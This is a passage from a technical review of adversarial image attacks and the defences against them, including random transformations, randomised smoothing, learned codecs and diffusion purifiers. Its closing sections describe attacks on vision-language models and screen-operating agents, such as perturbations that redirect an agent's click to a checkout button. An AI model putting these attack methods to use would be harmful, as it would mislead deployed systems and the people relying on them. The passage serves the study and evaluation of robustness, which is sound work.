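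Cornelius also found a mistake in the original experiments. The SHIELD software cropped every image to its centre before classifying it, a step intended only for training, and the attacks hadn't allowed for this. The crop accounted for a significant part of the robustness in the 2018 paper. The re-evaluation left out the crop, which may be one reason accuracy on clean images was lower than the original 72.1%.

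### The Barrage of Random Transforms

In 2019, Raff, Sylvester and colleagues extended this approach with the Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT). It draws several transformations from a large and varied set, including blurs, noise, colour changes and JPEG compression, and applies them in random order. They reported a robust accuracy on ImageNet 24 times that of earlier defences.

They tested it with an adaptive attack. Some of the transformations have no useful gradient, so they trained a small neural network to imitate each one and took gradients through the imitations, a form of BPDA. In *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022) suspected that the imitations were poor. The original code and model weren't public, so they rebuilt BaRT on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, and attacked it at 16/255 with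 gradients obtained in three ways.

Its accuracy was 88.1% on clean images and 52.3% under an attack like the original one. Accuracy fell to 36.5% when the attack treated every transformation as if it left the image unchanged, and to 25.2% when it used true gradients wherever they existed and imitations only for the rest. The imitations had therefore weakened the attack. According to the paper, this was because each pixel an imitation network produced could depend only on pixels fewer than 11 places away, while cropping and enlarging a 224-pixel image moves its content much further. With several transformations in a row, one bad imitation could also spoil the gradient for all of them.

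#### A better defence and a better attack

Sitawarin and colleagues then tried to build the strongest possible defence of this type. They used only transformations with true gradients, so that a failed attack couldn't be due to bad approximations, and searched automatically for the most robust settings. The defence classified several randomly transformed copies of each image and averaged the probabilities. On Imagenette, accuracy was 89.0% without an attack and 70.8% under the ordinary expectation over transformation attack, which could have been mistaken for a successful defence.

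The weakness of that attack was its noisy gradient estimate. The gradient changes with every draw of the transformations, and if it varies widely, an average over a few draws often points the wrong way. If the true average gradient for one pixel value is 1 and individual draws have a standard deviation of 30, the average of ten draws has the right sign only 54% of the time. After 40 steps of equal size, about a quarter of such values would have moved in the wrong direction overall, compared with fewer than 1 in 200 after 1,000 steps.

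Sitawarin and colleagues made three changes to reduce this noise or its effect:

- The attack averages the network's raw scores over the draws first, then tries to raise the highest wrong score above the right one. Ordinary expectation over transformation computes a separate cross-entropy loss for each draw.
- It gives more weight to gradients that flow through the network's skip connections, which are shortcuts past groups of layers. Earlier work had found that such gradients transfer better between models.
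- It combines several running averages of past gradients, so that one misleading draw has little effect on the next step.

Together, the three changes reduced accuracy from 70.8% to 6.3%. The third alone reduced it to 23%, and the first two to 51%. AutoAttack left accuracy at 85.5%, partly because most of its attacks stop at the first misclassification, which may be due to chance in a single random transformation. A researcher who relied on AutoAttack would therefore have greatly overestimated the defence's robustness.

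The table compares the defence with adversarial training under the best attack, at 16/255 on Imagenette and 8/255 on CIFAR-10.

| Defence | Imagenette, clean | Imagenette, attacked | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random transformations | 89.0% | 6.3% | 81.1% | 29.9% |
| Random transformations and adversarial training | 88.8% | 8.7% | 80.7% | 41.3% |
| Adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) | 78.3% | 37.1% | 81.9% | 45.3% |

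The random defence kept some robustness on CIFAR-10, but adversarial training alone gave more at about the same clean accuracy. Combining the two was difficult because the new attack needs over 1,000 steps to reach full strength, and running that many during training would take too much computing. Sitawarin and colleagues used 50 steps, so the network learned mainly from weak attacks.

### Training a model to tolerate the transformations

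Strong transformations also damage clean images, so designers usually retrain the classifier on transformed images. Gao, Shumailov and colleagues argue in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* (2022) that this retraining weakens the defence.

A random transformation t defends a classifier f against an attacked image x̂ if f(x̂) is wrong but f(t(x̂)) is right, so the defence depends on the transformation changing the classifier's answer. Retraining teaches the classifier to give the same answer before and after the transformation. If it learned this perfectly, for attacked images as well as clean ones, f(t(x̂)) would always equal f(x̂) and the defence would do nothing. The designer therefore has to trade off how well the classifier copes with the transformations against how many of its mistakes they correct.

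Real classifiers never learn this perfectly, and what they learn from clean images may not fully apply to attacked ones, so the argument implies a gradual loss of protection. In SHIELD, retraining instead raised accuracy by more than seven percentage points under strong perturbations. But those attacks targeted the network as it was before retraining, while Gao and colleagues are concerned with attacks on the network in use.

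Their other main finding is that most of these defences have too little randomness to stop even standard PGD. Each step of an ordinary iterated attack already uses a new random draw, so over many steps the attack does much of the same averaging as expectation over transformation. Researchers had long assumed that a random defence would at least force the attacker to switch to that method, which takes several times as much computing. The tuned defence of Sitawarin and colleagues is an exception, since it withstood much more than standard PGD before it fell.

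In slides on the work, Gao accepts that random preprocessing still makes black-box attacks harder, which agrees with the contest results. Gao suggests using randomness to choose between parts of a system that an attacker would have to defeat separately, such as unrelated models or independent patches of an image.

### Attackers who can try again

A random defence may give different answers for the same image, which can help an attacker who is allowed to retry. If it misclassifies an attacked image in 10% of runs, an attacker who uploads the image 20 times has an 88% chance of at least one error. If the defence averaged over many random draws before answering, it would almost always give the right label, and retrying would rarely help.

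The tests above mostly report average accuracy over random draws, which doesn't capture this risk. For example, Sitawarin and colleagues reported an average accuracy of 85.5% under AutoAttack on Imagenette, but 77.3% if one misclassification at any point during the attack counted as a failure.

*Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) concludes that randomness can directly increase vulnerability to repeated attempts and that defences often work just as well without it. It recommends avoiding randomness wherever possible. Designers who use it should also test a version of the defence without the randomness, as Das and colleagues in effect did with their eight fixed votes.

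### Filters trained to disagree

In *DRIFT*, a paper unrelated to Tae and Lee's of the same name, Guesmi and Shafique (2025) argue that earlier random defences failed because the gradients through different transformations pointed in similar directions, which made their average a good guide for the attacker. They therefore trained four small filters with a penalty on the squared cosine of the angle between two filters' gradients, which pushes the gradients towards being perpendicular. Each image passes through one filter, chosen at random, and then to an unmodified classifier.

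They tested older defences as well as their own on four ImageNet classifiers, using adaptive PGD with 40 steps at 4/255. Accuracy fell to 0% on all four with JPEG compression, and to between 5% and 11% with BaRT. These results agree with the earlier refutations. The paper's tests with attacks that don't account for the defence are less reliable, because JPEG at quality 50 reduced a ResNet's clean accuracy to 45.0%, while Das and colleagues measured 72.3% for what seems to be the same type of network.

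For their own defence, they report accuracies of 54% to 64% under the attack that combines BPDA with expectation over transformation. These figures are probably too high. The filters have true gradients, so using BPDA's approximation only weakens the attack, and accuracy without BPDA was 48% to 57%. The attack also averaged over only five random draws per step. When Guesmi and Shafique increased this to 20 on one of the classifiers, a vision transformer, accuracy fell from 57.6% to 38.6% at 4/255 and from 37.5% to 18.5% at 8/255. Accuracy was still falling between 10 and 20 draws.

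With only four filters, an attacker can compute the gradient through each one and get the exact average, instead of estimating it from random draws. This takes four computations, while five random draws take five and miss at least one filter 77% of the time. An attack that used the exact average over many more steps would be a much better test of the defence.

Perpendicular gradients also give only limited protection. According to the paper's theorem, a perturbation computed for one filter will rarely fool the others, but an attacker can target all four together. If the four gradients are perpendicular and equally long, a step along their sum changes each filter's loss half as much as a step of the same Euclidean length aimed at that filter alone. To a first approximation, the attacker therefore needs a perturbation twice as large. With n filters the factor is √n, so 16 filters would only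 raise it to four.

Guesmi and Shafique checked that their gradients weren't vanishing and that the loss changed smoothly around an image. These checks rule out the kind of failure that rounding causes in JPEG, but not noise from disagreement between random draws. That noise made the tuned defence of Sitawarin and colleagues look robust until a better attack reduced it. The filters may have made the classifiers more robust, but they also increase this noise by design, so the tests so far can't show how much of the remaining accuracy is real.

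### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing also relies on random changes to the image, but it comes with a proof. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter published the standard version in 2019. The software adds random noise to every pixel value, classifies the result, repeats this many times and returns the most common label. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If the classifier gives the winning label to a share p of all possible noisy copies, no perturbation with a Euclidean size below

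R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the answer. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a share p of normally distributed values fall.

The proof starts from the fact that a perturbation of size r moves the centre of the cloud of noisy copies by a distance r. The winning label covers some region of the space of images, which contains a share p of the original cloud. Of all regions with that share, the one that loses most from the move has a flat border at right angles to it, at a distance of σ · Φ⁻¹(p) from the original image. After the move, it still contains a share

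Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ )

of the cloud. This is more than half as long as r is less than R, so the winning label keeps its majority. The proof assumes nothing about the classifier and holds even if the attacker knows everything about the defence, because it covers every possible perturbation of that size.

With σ = 0.5 on the 0-to-1 scale and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33 and R is 1.16. At worst, a perturbation of size 0.5 would reduce the winning share to 91%, and one of size 1 to 63%.

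A Euclidean size of 1.16 is very small for a whole image. Spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a 224-by-224 colour image, it allows each value to change by 1.16/388, or about 0.76/255, which is less than one step in an ordinary image file. The guarantee also gives no protection against small visible marks. Changing all 12 values in a 2-by-2-pixel patch by half the range gives a Euclidean size of √(12 × 0.25), or 1.73, which is outside the guarantee. Changing only two of those pixels gives 1.22, which is still outside it.

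A defender can increase R by adding more noise, but noise with σ = 0.5 already moves a typical value by about 128 steps out of 255, and the classifier has to recognise objects through it. The other way is to raise p, which the defender can only estimate by sampling. If all of 1,000 noisy copies get the same label, the defender can be 99.9% confident that p is at least 0.993, which gives a radius of 1.23. If all of 100,000 copies get the same label, the radius rises by just over half, to 1.91, but this takes a hundred times as much computing.

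Guesmi and Shafique quote certified results for two ImageNet models. SmoothAdv (2019) combines smoothing with adversarial training and uses a ResNet-50. Certifying Adapters (2024) uses a vision transformer. The table gives the share of images that each model provably classifies correctly under any perturbation up to the stated size. The second column expresses that size as an equal change to every value of a 224-by-224 image.

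| Euclidean size | Change per value | SmoothAdv, ResNet-50 | Certifying Adapters, vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.33/255 | 56.0% | 71.8% |
| 1.0 | 0.66/255 | 45.0% | 53.6% |
| 1.5 | 0.99/255 | 38.0% | 45.8% |
| 2.0 | 1.31/255 | 28.0% | 34.2% |
| 3.0 | 1.97/255 | 20.0% | 21.2% |

The newer result is much better at small sizes but almost the same at a size of 3, and some of the gain may come from the newer type of network. A budget of 8/255 allows a Euclidean size of up to 12.2, four times the largest in the table. Guesmi and Shafique report higher accuracy for their own defence at every size, but they warn that their figures apply only to the attacks they ran, whereas the certified figures hold against any attack.

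Smoothing and certified masking cover almost opposite cases. A patch that covers 2% of a 224-by-224 image and changes every value it covers by half the range has a Euclidean size of about 27, far beyond what smoothing can certify. PatchCleanser's guarantee would not hold for the faint changes to a whole picture that smoothing covers.

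## Learned compression and generative image cleaning

A neural network trained on photographs can rebuild an attacked image as a plausible picture. This may remove more of the perturbation than JPEG compression, blurring or resizing, which follow fixed rules that aren't based on what photographs look like. Researchers have tested this idea with learned codecs, which compress images, and with diffusion models, which generate them.

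### Fidelity and realism

A codec is a program that compresses a file and restores it. JPEG applies the same cosine transform to every picture, while a learned codec uses neural networks. *Exploring adversarial robustness of JPEG AI* (Kovalev, Bychkov and colleagues, 2024) describes JPEG AI, the first image compression standard built entirely on neural networks. An encoder network converts the image into an array of numbers, which software rounds and packs into a file. A decoder network then rebuilds the picture from the rounded numbers.

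Developers usually train the two networks together to minimise

(file size) + λ · (distortion) − β · (realism)

Distortion is the average difference between each output and its original, so low distortion means high fidelity. Realism is how closely the outputs as a group resemble natural photographs, without comparing them to their originals. The weights λ and β set how much distortion and realism count.

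These two goals conflict. Suppose a compressed file no longer records whether a pixel in a tree's leaves was 100 or 140, and both are equally likely. A decoder that outputs 120 is off by 20 either way, for a squared error of 400. This is the lowest average possible, but doing it across the whole tree blurs the leaves. A decoder that picks 100 or 140 at random is exactly right half the time and off by 40 the other half. Its average squared error is 800, but the leaves look sharp.

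Räber and colleagues argue that making decompressed images realistic helps a classifier in two ways. It reduces compression artefacts, which lower the classifier's accuracy by making images differ from those it trained on, and it adds invented texture that can obscure what remains of a perturbation.

### Learned codecs against JPEG

In April 2025, the same group's *Human Aligned Compression for Robust Models* compared JPEG at quality 25 with two learned codecs on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. ELIC is trained for low distortion. HiFiC is also trained for realism, using a second network that learns to distinguish its outputs from real photographs. The table shows accuracy under a ten-step iterated gradient sign attack. In the white-box columns, the attacker computed gradients through both the codec and the classifier.

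| Classifier | Codec | Unaware, 8/255 | White-box, 4/255 | White-box, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | JPEG | 98% | 28% | 21% |
| ResNet-50 | ELIC | 98% | 54% | 28% |
| ResNet-50 | HiFiC | 96% | 38% | 20% |
| Vision transformer | JPEG | 56% | 11% | 4% |
| Vision transformer | ELIC | 97% | 50% | 20% |
| Vision transformer | HiFiC | 98% | 26% | 8% |

The learned codecs did much better than JPEG on the vision transformer, and they also did better on the ResNet-50 at 4/255. But HiFiC did no better than JPEG on the ResNet-50 at 8/255, and every codec lost most of its benefit once the attacker took it into account.

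The learned codecs also compressed the images much more, to about 0.15 bits per pixel, compared with 0.78 for JPEG. Even at quality 5, JPEG needed 0.35 bits per pixel, and that setting sharply reduced the vision transformer's accuracy on clean images. Classifying an image took 5 milliseconds without a defence, 8 with JPEG and 14 with either learned codec.

The April paper also reported that compressing an image repeatedly made the defence stronger. In August 2025, Räber and colleagues withdrew this conclusion, having found that the extra rounds made the attacker's gradients less useful without protecting the classifier. They tested a defence that compressed ImageNet images with JPEG 50 times, using attacks at 8/255. When the attacker took gradients through all 50 rounds, accuracy was 67.92%, barely below the 69.92% on clean images. Accuracy against the same defence fell to 7.10% when the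 attacker took gradients through only one round.

### Adaptive attacks on learned codecs

The August study, *Keep It Real*, tested more codecs on ImageNet. Two of them, MRIC and CRDR, have an adjustable realism setting. The basic white-box attack was PGD with gradients taken through the codec, using a smooth approximation for JPEG. Räber and colleagues added four adaptive attacks:

- Straight-through BPDA is BPDA with the identity function.
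- U-Net BPDA trains a separate image-to-image network to imitate the codec and takes gradients through the imitation.
- The attack on the compression model ignores the classifier and tries to make the codec's output as different as possible from its input.
- The adaptive realism attack computes gradients with the codec set to a different level of realism, choosing the level that does the most damage.

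The table gives the accuracy of a ResNet-50 under whichever attack worked best. Without a codec, it classifies about 80% of clean images correctly.

| Codec | Realism | No attack | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG | Low | 70.30% | 5.19% | 0.24% | 0.01% |
| Hyperprior | Low | 78.73% | 0.98% | 0.02% | 0.00% |
| HiFiC | High | 61.53% | 11.83% | 6.65% | 1.80% |
| ELIC | Low | 60.03% | 16.43% | 4.98% | 0.34% |
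| CRDR | Low | 46.02% | 16.30% | 8.60% | 2.96% |
| CRDR | High | 61.72% | 34.50% | 21.18% | 7.98% |
| MRIC | Low | 52.80% | 26.68% | 12.20% | 2.90% |
| MRIC | High | 63.06% | 39.00% | 21.10% | 6.40% |

MRIC and CRDR give the clearest comparison because only the realism setting changes. Higher realism improved the classifier's accuracy under attack with both, at every perturbation budget. Some of this gain is unrelated to the attacks, since higher realism also improved accuracy on unattacked images. A smaller advantage remains after accounting for this. At 4/255, the classifier kept 62% of its clean accuracy with MRIC at high realism and 51% at low realism.

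Realism alone can't explain the differences in robustness. HiFiC's outputs are designed to look more natural, yet HiFiC was less robust than low-realism MRIC at every perturbation budget and less robust than ELIC at 4/255. None of the codecs offered much protection at 16/255.

### Are the gradients hidden?

Hyperprior is a clear case of gradient masking, also called obfuscated gradients. At 4/255, PGD through the codec left accuracy at 78.84%, the same as on clean images, while U-Net BPDA reduced it to 0.98%. In a longer test, replacing Hyperprior's gradients with random numbers made almost no difference, so the gradients contained no useful information.

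Räber and colleagues give several reasons to think that CRDR's robustness at high realism is different. At 4/255, attacks using true gradients reduced accuracy to 35.88%, while those using approximations reduced it to 47.62% (U-Net BPDA) and 56.36% (the straight-through version). With a budget of 16/255 and 400 steps, accuracy fell to 1.30%. The loss around attacked images was about as irregular at low realism as at high realism, with standard deviations of 0.33 and 0.32.

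This shows that CRDR's gradients are usable and that realism doesn't make them worse, but the attack may still have missed many harmful perturbations. The corresponding standard deviation without a codec was 0.05, so CRDR made the loss far more irregular at either setting. An attack can also succeed with poor gradients if its budget is large enough. At 16/255, U-Net BPDA did more damage than true gradients, which suggests some gradient masking at that budget.

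The number of attack steps had a large effect. Most of the study's PGD attacks used ten steps, but a test on 5,000 images used up to 400.

| PGD steps | CRDR, low realism, 4/255 | CRDR, high realism, 4/255 | CRDR, high realism, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16.24% | 36.10% | 24.36% |
| 50 | 9.38% | 23.30% | 10.86% |
| 100 | 8.24% | 20.84% | 8.86% |
| 400 | 7.68% | 19.22% | 6.46% |

At 4/255, the longer attack cut high-realism accuracy nearly in half. Realism still helped, but the ten-step figures greatly overstate how much protection CRDR gives. MRIC's 39.00% is even less certain, because the researchers attacked MRIC only with PGD and didn't report a longer run. If its accuracy fell by the same proportion as CRDR's, it would be about 21%.

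The codec also failed to improve classifiers that were already robust. Räber and colleagues put CRDR in front of 11 leading models from RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers. Under PGD at 4/255, the models had accuracies of 58% to 71% without the codec, and adding it lowered each model's accuracy by 4 to 6 percentage points.

### Cleaning an image with a diffusion model

A diffusion model is a neural network trained to remove random noise from images. It can generate a new picture by starting from pure noise and removing a little at a time. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, used such a model to clean attacked images before an ordinary classifier sees them. Their method, DiffPure, begins by adding noise:

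xₜ = √α · x + √(1 − α) · z

Here x is the attacked image, z is random noise with a standard deviation of 1, and α falls from nearly 1 towards 0 as the number of noise steps t increases. The diffusion model then works backwards from xₜ. At each step it estimates the noise, removes part of it and adds a smaller amount of fresh noise, until it reaches a clean-looking image.

*Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Lee and Kim, 2023) tests a noise schedule in which 100 of 1,000 steps bring α to about 0.90. The added noise then has a standard deviation of 0.32 on the −1 to 1 scale usual for diffusion models, or about 41/255 in pixel values. This is five times the size of an 8/255 perturbation, so the perturbation is impossible to see in the noisy image.

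Too little noise leaves the perturbation in place. Too much destroys the content the classifier needs, and the diffusion model may then rebuild the picture as something else. Lee and Kim varied the noise from 30 to 300 steps on CIFAR-10. Accuracy on clean images fell steadily, while accuracy on attacked images rose until about 200 steps and then fell.

Nie and colleagues proved that adding noise makes the overall distributions of clean and attacked images more alike, but not that a useful amount of noise makes them the same. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and changing all of them by 8/255 adds up to a large shift. After 100 noise steps, the noisy copies of the clean image and those of the attacked image are still centred about ten standard deviations apart. The noise therefore hides the perturbation from a viewer without erasing it, and whether the perturbation survives depends on the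 denoising network.

*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) maps how purifiers respond to small changes and finds that they rarely restore the original response. More often, they weaken or redirect the perturbation.

### Getting a gradient through the denoiser

An adaptive attacker must compute gradients through every denoising step, and storing all the intermediate results takes too much memory. Nie and colleagues avoided this with the adjoint method, which computes the gradient by solving a second equation alongside the denoising process. They reported that, under AutoAttack, their denoising defense was up to 5.44 percentage points more accurate than adversarial training on CIFAR-10 and up to 7.68 points more accurate on ImageNet.

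The adjoint method is exact in theory but depends on the accuracy of a numerical solver. Lee and Kim instead removed the same amount of noise in fewer, larger steps, so they could compute gradients through the whole shortened process. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, DiffPure's accuracy under PGD was 74.38% with adjoint gradients and 46.84% with Lee and Kim's gradients. An adversarially trained classifier with the same architecture kept 66.01% under PGD.

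BPDA works well against JPEG but left DiffPure with 81.45% accuracy. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* attributes this to diffusion models altering even clean images, which makes the identity function a poor approximation of these models.

Later attacks computed exact gradients by saving only the intermediate images and recomputing each denoising step when they needed its gradient. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (Du, Hill and Cai, 2026) reports that this keeps memory use constant and roughly doubles the computing time. *DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024) identified errors in earlier programs of this kind. For example, rounding in some programs made the denoiser run at slightly different noise levels when computing the image and the gradient.

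The table compares these tests of DiffPure, with budgets of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet.

| Test | Gradients | How the test scores an image | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | Adjoint | One purification | 70.64% | 40.93% |
| Lee and Kim | Shortened process | One purification | 46.84% | 38.71% |
| Du and colleagues | Exact | Average of 50 purifications | 41.76% | 22% |
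| Kassis and colleagues | Exact | Majority of 10 (CIFAR-10) or 8 (ImageNet) | 39.45% | 29.69% |
| Kassis and colleagues | Exact | Wrong if any of the 10 or 8 is wrong | 17.19% | 12.11% |

The rows aren't fully comparable, because Kassis and colleagues used larger classifiers. On the larger ImageNet classifier, Du and colleagues measured 34%. Their ImageNet results come from only 100 images, so each has a standard error of four or five percentage points.

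#### What counts as a success

DiffPure draws new noise each time it purifies an image, so like other random defences it is vulnerable to repeated attempts. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) argue in *DiffHammer* that testing a single purification understates this risk. To account for this, the last row of the table counts any failure against the defence.

Du and colleagues warn of the opposite error, counting an attack as successful after one unlucky purification. *DiffAttack* (2023) reported reducing DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 46.88%. When Du and colleagues ran its attack and averaged 50 purifications of each image, accuracy was 61.57%.

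A website operator who purifies each upload once and allows unlimited attempts should expect a result close to the worst-case figure. Averaging many purifications can give roughly 40% on CIFAR-10 at this budget, but it takes many times as much computation.

Much of the remaining protection may come from randomness. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) tests diffusion purifiers against attackers who know the random draws as well as the model. It concludes that the purifiers mainly make effective attack directions hard to find and cannot remove the perturbation itself.

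#### Low-frequency attacks

Averaging doesn't help against every attack. Kassis and colleagues also built an attack that passes the image through a chain of adjustable smoothing filters, with different weights at each pixel. This spreads the changes over neighbouring pixels and produces a low-frequency perturbation, which the added noise masks less effectively. Even with majority voting, DiffPure's accuracy fell to 0% on three ImageNet classifiers and about 3% on two CIFAR-10 classifiers. Accuracy was only 0.78% with DiffPure in front of an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier.

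This attack has no pixel budget, so its success rates aren't directly comparable to those of attacks limited to 8/255. It instead limits LPIPS distance to 0.05, which Kassis and colleagues say guarantees that people won't notice the change. They took the threshold from earlier work and didn't run a new viewing test, so some of the changes may be visible.

### Newer purifiers and their costs

Lee and Kim also proposed a stronger defence, which purifies each image eight times, starting with small amounts of noise, and combines ten such runs. Against perturbations of 4/255 on ImageNet, its accuracy was 42.15%. Räber and colleagues object that Lee and Kim tested it only with the attack that had broken DiffPure. They used perturbations of 8/255 to attack a weakened version with nine denoising steps, and its accuracy was about 20% after allowing for errors on clean images. However, they started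 with only 64 images and can't say how the full defence would have done.

Diffusion purifiers can also make a robust classifier worse, as CRDR did. When Lee and Kim put one in front of an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model, the model's robust accuracy fell from 69.03% to 58.24% with 100 noise steps and to 52.97% with 200.

MimicDiffusion generates a picture from pure noise and uses the attacked image only as a guide. The MimicDiffusion paper reported 92.67% accuracy under adaptive attack on CIFAR-10. Kassis and colleagues found that that attack had left out the gradients through the guidance. When they included these gradients, accuracy fell to 25.78% with majority voting and 2.73% in the worst case.

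In *TARO*, Wesego and Rooshenas (2026) tried to avoid choosing a single noise level. Their purifier denoises a heavily noised copy of the image and a lightly noised one, then uses the difference between the results to restore detail to the first. They report better robustness than earlier diffusion purifiers against attacks that limit the largest change to any pixel, but found attacks that limit the Euclidean size of the change harder to resist. The purifier adjusts the image repeatedly, and they warn that testing with attacks that don't take gradients through these adjustments can make such defences look much stronger than they are.

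Even an attack that uses exact gradients may not have run long enough. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested purifiers on web-shop pages given to AI agents. Continuing the attack on 20 pages and adding a restart lowered one purifier's accuracy by 2.5 percentage points and another's by 15. In a check of only ten pages with a budget of 128/255, half the full range, the two purifiers still had accuracies of 30% and 35%. An attack allowed such large changes should almost always succeed, so this one may have been missing harmful changes.

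Purification is slow, which limits both its use and its testing. Räber and colleagues report that Lee and Kim's defence needs over an hour to process 100 images on an RTX 3090 graphics card, compared with 1.5 seconds for CRDR and 0.5 seconds for the classifier. Their small attack on the weakened version processed only 16 images a day on each A100, a much more powerful processor. Du and colleagues say that 100 attack steps against DiffPure can take several days. Researchers therefore often test purifiers on a few hundred images, with fewer attack steps than they would use against a faster defence.

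### Attacks on the codec itself

A learned codec gives attackers another neural network to target. They can make it produce a bad reconstruction or an unusually large file even if no classifier ever sees the result. Kovalev and colleagues tested three versions of JPEG AI and several other neural codecs with six white-box attacks. They measured the damage as

Δ = Q(x, C(x)) − Q(x′, C(x′))

where x is the original image, x′ the attacked one, C(·) the codec's output and Q a score for how closely two images match. If a codec normally scores 35 decibels but only 25 on the attacked image, Δ is 10. Subtracting the two scores separates the effect of the attack from the ordinary loss in compression.

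JPEG AI was relatively robust compared with the other codecs, and version 6.1 was more robust than 5.1. Its simpler operating mode resisted attacks better than the one designed for stronger compression. Kovalev and colleagues computed the attacks on JPEG AI's core network, then tested them on both that network and the complete codec with its extra filters and tools. An attacker who accounted for those tools might do more damage. The results are averages over several attack settings, so they don't correspond to a single budget.

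CDC, a codec that reconstructs images with a diffusion model, was the least robust. Räber and colleagues did not test diffusion codecs because these codecs require so much computation, but suggested that the codecs' high realism might make them especially good defences. Both could be true, because a codec can reconstruct an image badly without changing how a classifier labels it. When Räber and colleagues attacked CRDR's reconstruction directly at 4/255, the ResNet-50's accuracy fell only from 61.72% to 55.67%, far less than when they targeted the classifier's prediction.

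Kovalev and colleagues also found that attacked images produced larger compressed files, even when the attacker was only trying to damage the picture. They attribute this to the perturbations' noise-like structure, which takes more data to encode. An attacker can also increase file size deliberately by maximising bits per pixel, which would raise storage and transmission costs for a service that compresses its users' uploads.

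## Tests on vision-language models and image-processing software

Most of the experiments so far fed pixel arrays directly to a classifier or a defence. Users of commercial AI systems upload files instead, and software alters the image before the model receives it. This processing can destroy a perturbation, but it can also turn a harmless-looking image into an attack.

### From upload to model

A website or app may compress a picture again before the image-processing software receives it. The software decodes the file into pixel values. If the picture is larger than the system accepts, the software shrinks it, and may then crop it or cut it into tiles that the model processes separately. A vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and answers in text, then divides the picture into small patches and turns them into lists of numbers called visual tokens.

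An outside attacker seldom knows the software's settings. Suppose they design a perturbation for a screenshot 2,000 pixels wide and expect the software to halve the image's width. If the software shrinks the width to 1,500 pixels instead, each new pixel mixes the old ones in different proportions, and any tile borders fall in different places.

Attackers can sometimes work out the settings. Trail of Bits' *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025) describes how the security company's researchers identified the methods several commercial systems use to shrink images. They used test images of checkerboards, concentric circles and slanted edges, in which different methods leave different artefacts.

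Recompression alone stops many attacks that don't account for it. *How stealthy is stealthy?* (2025) tested black-box attacks and counted an attacked image as surviving JPEG if the attack lost less than 0.05 of its confidence. Only 15.33% of the images from Square Attack, which overlays large squares on a picture, survived. Very few images from two versions of the SimBA attack remained effective. The ECLIPSE attack, which blurs its perturbations, did best, as the earlier calculations would suggest.

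Some attacks survive compression, however. *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* used perturbation budgets from 2/255 to 8/255 to make AI-generated images pass as real. The detectors generally still misclassified the attacked images after JPEG compression or blurring, in comparisons with real images distorted in the same way.

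### Models that operate a screen

Some AI agents operate a computer by looking at a screenshot and choosing where to click. *MissClick* (Ran and Zhao, 2026) attacks two models that make this choice, OS-Atlas and UGround. Both write the click's position as coordinates from 0 to 1,000, so changing the first digit of 350 from 3 to 4 moves the click by a tenth of the screen, while changing the last digit by one moves it by only a thousandth.

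The untargeted attack uses the model's probabilities to calculate the average value of each digit, combines these averages into a position, and uses PGD to push that position away from the correct one. This method works less well in a targeted attack, because the average can match the target digit even when the model outputs a different one. In the paper's example, a digit has a 48% chance of being 1, a 16% chance of being 8 and a 36% chance of being 9. The average is 5, but the model outputs 1.

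The targeted attack therefore raises the probability of each wanted digit and gives the larger place values more weight. For one three-digit coordinate, it minimises

−(100 · log p₁ + 10 · log p₂ + log p₃) / 111

where p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the probabilities of the wanted hundreds, tens and ones digits. Compared with equal weights, this raised targeted success from 35.24% to 44.86% on OS-Atlas and from 50.69% to 62.67% on UGround. In one example, it moved a click from a quantity field to the checkout button.

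These attacks had full access to the model, a budget of 16/255 and 100 steps. The test set had 1,272 tasks on desktop, web and phone screens. Ran and Zhao attacked each model only on the tasks it got right with the clean screenshot. On a smaller set of tasks, a budget of 4/255 still gave targeted success rates of 24.91% and 34.67%.

Ran and Zhao then processed the finished screenshots with JPEG at quality 75 or a light blur.

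| Model | Processing | Clean accuracy | Untargeted success | Targeted success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OS-Atlas | None | 84.20% | 75.07% | 44.86% |
| OS-Atlas | JPEG, quality 75 | 79.25% | 19.61% | 4.55% |
| OS-Atlas | Blur | 80.82% | 20.92% | 3.12% |
| UGround | None | 88.29% | 72.93% | 62.67% |
| UGround | JPEG, quality 75 | 87.50% | 16.83% | 3.75% |
| UGround | Blur | 87.66% | 13.09% | 2.25% |

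Some of the remaining untargeted successes are probably due to the compression. JPEG lowered OS-Atlas's clean accuracy by 4.95 percentage points, so it must have made the model fail at least 5.9% of the tasks it had got right. Clicks that miss because of compression count as successes for the attacker.

JPEG compression reduces a model's total errors only if enough screenshots contain the untargeted attack. The threshold is about 10% of screenshots for OS-Atlas and under 2% for UGround, which loses less accuracy to compression. These figures assume that the attacker does not account for JPEG and that the models still fail the tasks they failed on clean screenshots.

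These calculations don't apply to an attacker who plans for compression. Tae and Lee recovered part of their robot patch's effect by including JPEG compression in the attack. Ran and Zhao say their results don't establish robustness against such an attacker.

### Transfer to other models

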